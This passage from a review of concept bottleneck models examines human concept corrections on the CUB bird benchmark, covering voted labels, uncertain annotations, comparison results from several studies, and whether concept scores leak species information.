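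Later work has mostly found better ways to choose which concepts to ask about. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts that had the most uncertain predictions. Chauhan and colleagues also considered how much each answer was likely to change the prediction, and reported gains of 5–10% over competing methods with five questions, across CUB and two medical datasets. They suggested that people could answer such questions without being able to name the bird, but their experiments used stored labels instead of asking anyone.

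The practice continues in 2026. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy after correcting the top-ranked of the 112 concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies a picture from a written caption. Its "human intervention" test involves no human and adds the top-ranked concept for the correct species to the caption. On the 20 species that the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. The test therefore partly measures how well the model uses a hint about the answer.

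### Birds that look unlike the rest of their species

When labels are set by voting, correcting a concept to its true value can be harmful. Shin and colleagues found that, for the black terns with white underparts, corrections lowered the error only when they changed the predicted colour to black, which is the voted value but is wrong for those birds.

Suppose the label predictor takes one point off a species' score for each concept that doesn't match its code. Changing the underparts from black to white creates two mismatches for the black tern, which loses two points, and removes two for any species with white underparts, which gains two. The true answer therefore moves the comparison four points in the wrong direction.

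Shin and colleagues give one species as an example and don't count how many birds are affected. But the same thing happens wherever a minority of a species differs from the majority vote, including males, females or young birds that are outnumbered in the training photographs.

### When people are unsure

Collins and colleagues studied corrections from people who aren't certain. They started with CUB's certainty scores and had to guess what probability each one represented, because nobody knows how sure workers were when they marked an answer "probably". Different guesses sometimes greatly changed a corrected CEM's accuracy.

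They also had to decide which values a worker's doubt applied to. Suppose a worker marks a wing as "probably" black, and "probably" means 70%. One reading gives black 70% and each of the other five wing colours 30%, which adds up to 220%. Another spreads the doubt over only one or two plausible alternatives, such as grey. The first reading made corrections much less useful, presumably because it treats the worker as doubtful about colours they had ruled out.

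Collins and colleagues also found markedly higher accuracy after corrections when they averaged the workers' answers over each species than when they used the answers for each photograph. Averaging removes workers' mistakes, but it also brings back a fixed list of attributes for each species.

CUB-S, collected to provide better data, contains 4,984 sets of probabilities, one for each attribute group in each description. People tended to give likely values too much probability and unlikely ones too little, often rounding to 100 or 0. People describing the same picture could differ considerably, especially on wing shape and wing pattern.

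Collins and colleagues then used these human answers to correct CEMs. Even with an idealised procedure that knew the true species and always chose the most helpful answer next, accuracy rose at first and then fell as only the less helpful answers remained. Upperparts colour was often among the last. A complete set of class-level answers, by contrast, identifies the bird. Their test was hard, though, because the team had deliberately included many photographs that the models got wrong.

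People put much of their probability on attributes that the 2020 filtering had removed, so the model couldn't receive some of what they reported. For example, if someone was certain that a cardinal's breast is red, the model would receive only zeros for the remaining breast colours.

### Corrections with the workers' own answers

Shin and colleagues also trained and corrected a model on CUB without the vote. Correcting concepts in random order, or starting with the least certain, didn't reduce the error. Starting with the model's worst mistakes, which requires knowing the answers in advance, reduced the error at first, but it began to rise again after about ten corrections.

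A more recent test gave a different result. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used the workers' answers on all 312 attributes for the first 25 species in CUB, about 1,400 photographs. They compared an ordinary bottleneck with a label-free one, which gets its concept labels from CLIP, and corrected both with those answers.

| Concepts corrected per photograph | Ordinary bottleneck | Label-free bottleneck |
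|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 84.8% |
| Up to 1 | 43.6% | 83.6% |
| Up to 10 | 42.5% | 83.3% |
| All | 70.6% | 44.5% |

These figures come from a single training run, so the small differences in the middle rows may be noise. Correcting all 312 attributes made a large difference, but it isn't practical to ask someone that many questions to identify a bird.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if one considers what happens when a person replaces every score. The label predictor then has only that person's answers to use, so those answers limit its accuracy. For all 200 species, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' answers reached 37.5% accuracy, while their plain bottleneck reached 58.2% using its own scores. Replacing all of those scores with the workers' answers should therefore lower accuracy by about 20 points or more. With 25 species, the workers'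 answers supported about 70% accuracy, so full correction could raise the ordinary model well above its initial 39.6% but should lower the label-free model well below its initial 84.8%.

Corrections can work well when the annotations are better. Skirzyński and colleagues ran the same test on Derm7pt, a set of skin images in which clinicians recorded seven concepts. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5% with one correction and to 83.8% with up to five. On the knee x-rays from 2020, where radiologists recorded the concepts for each image, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The weak results on CUB are therefore more a reason to doubt the benchmark than to doubt concept correction. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed use CUB, and list it among the datasets where correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose.

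The benefit of corrections depends on which concepts a person gets wrong, as well as how often. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on drawings of invented robots with two sources of corrections, each right about 80% of the time. Corrections from a simulated expert, equally reliable on every concept, produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. Those from a language model produced only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. On CUB, people's mistakes probably also cluster on the hard concepts, such as wing shape, so adding random errors to the class-level answers wouldn't make the simulated expert realistic.

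### Does a corrected score mean what the user thinks?

Saralajew and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if every answer were correct. A label predictor learns what "curved beak" means from the scores it receives in training. If those scores actually reflect other signs of the species, it learns to treat them as evidence of the species. A user who corrects the score by looking at the beak is then changing a number that represents those other signs rather than the beak's shape.

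Their audit tests whether scores depend on the evidence a person would inspect, which is a precondition for useful corrections. They state that they didn't evaluate interventions directly. Scores that barely change when the named part is blurred are a reason to expect problems with corrections, but they don't show how often a real correction would lead the model to a wrong prediction. The usual CUB experiment can't show this either, because its corrections come from the species' code and are therefore fully consistent with scores that follow the species.

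As a control, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" their robot models with the models' own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This changed no answers, so any loss of accuracy must come from overwriting the extra information in the scores. For robots selected for correction, a CEM trained on accurate concept labels lost 16.4 points with its own rounded predictions and gained 18.0 with the true answers. The plain bottleneck lost nothing with its rounded predictions and gained 25.4 points with the true answers. They didn't run this control on CUB, where it would help separate how much accuracy the answers add from how much is lost by overwriting the scores.
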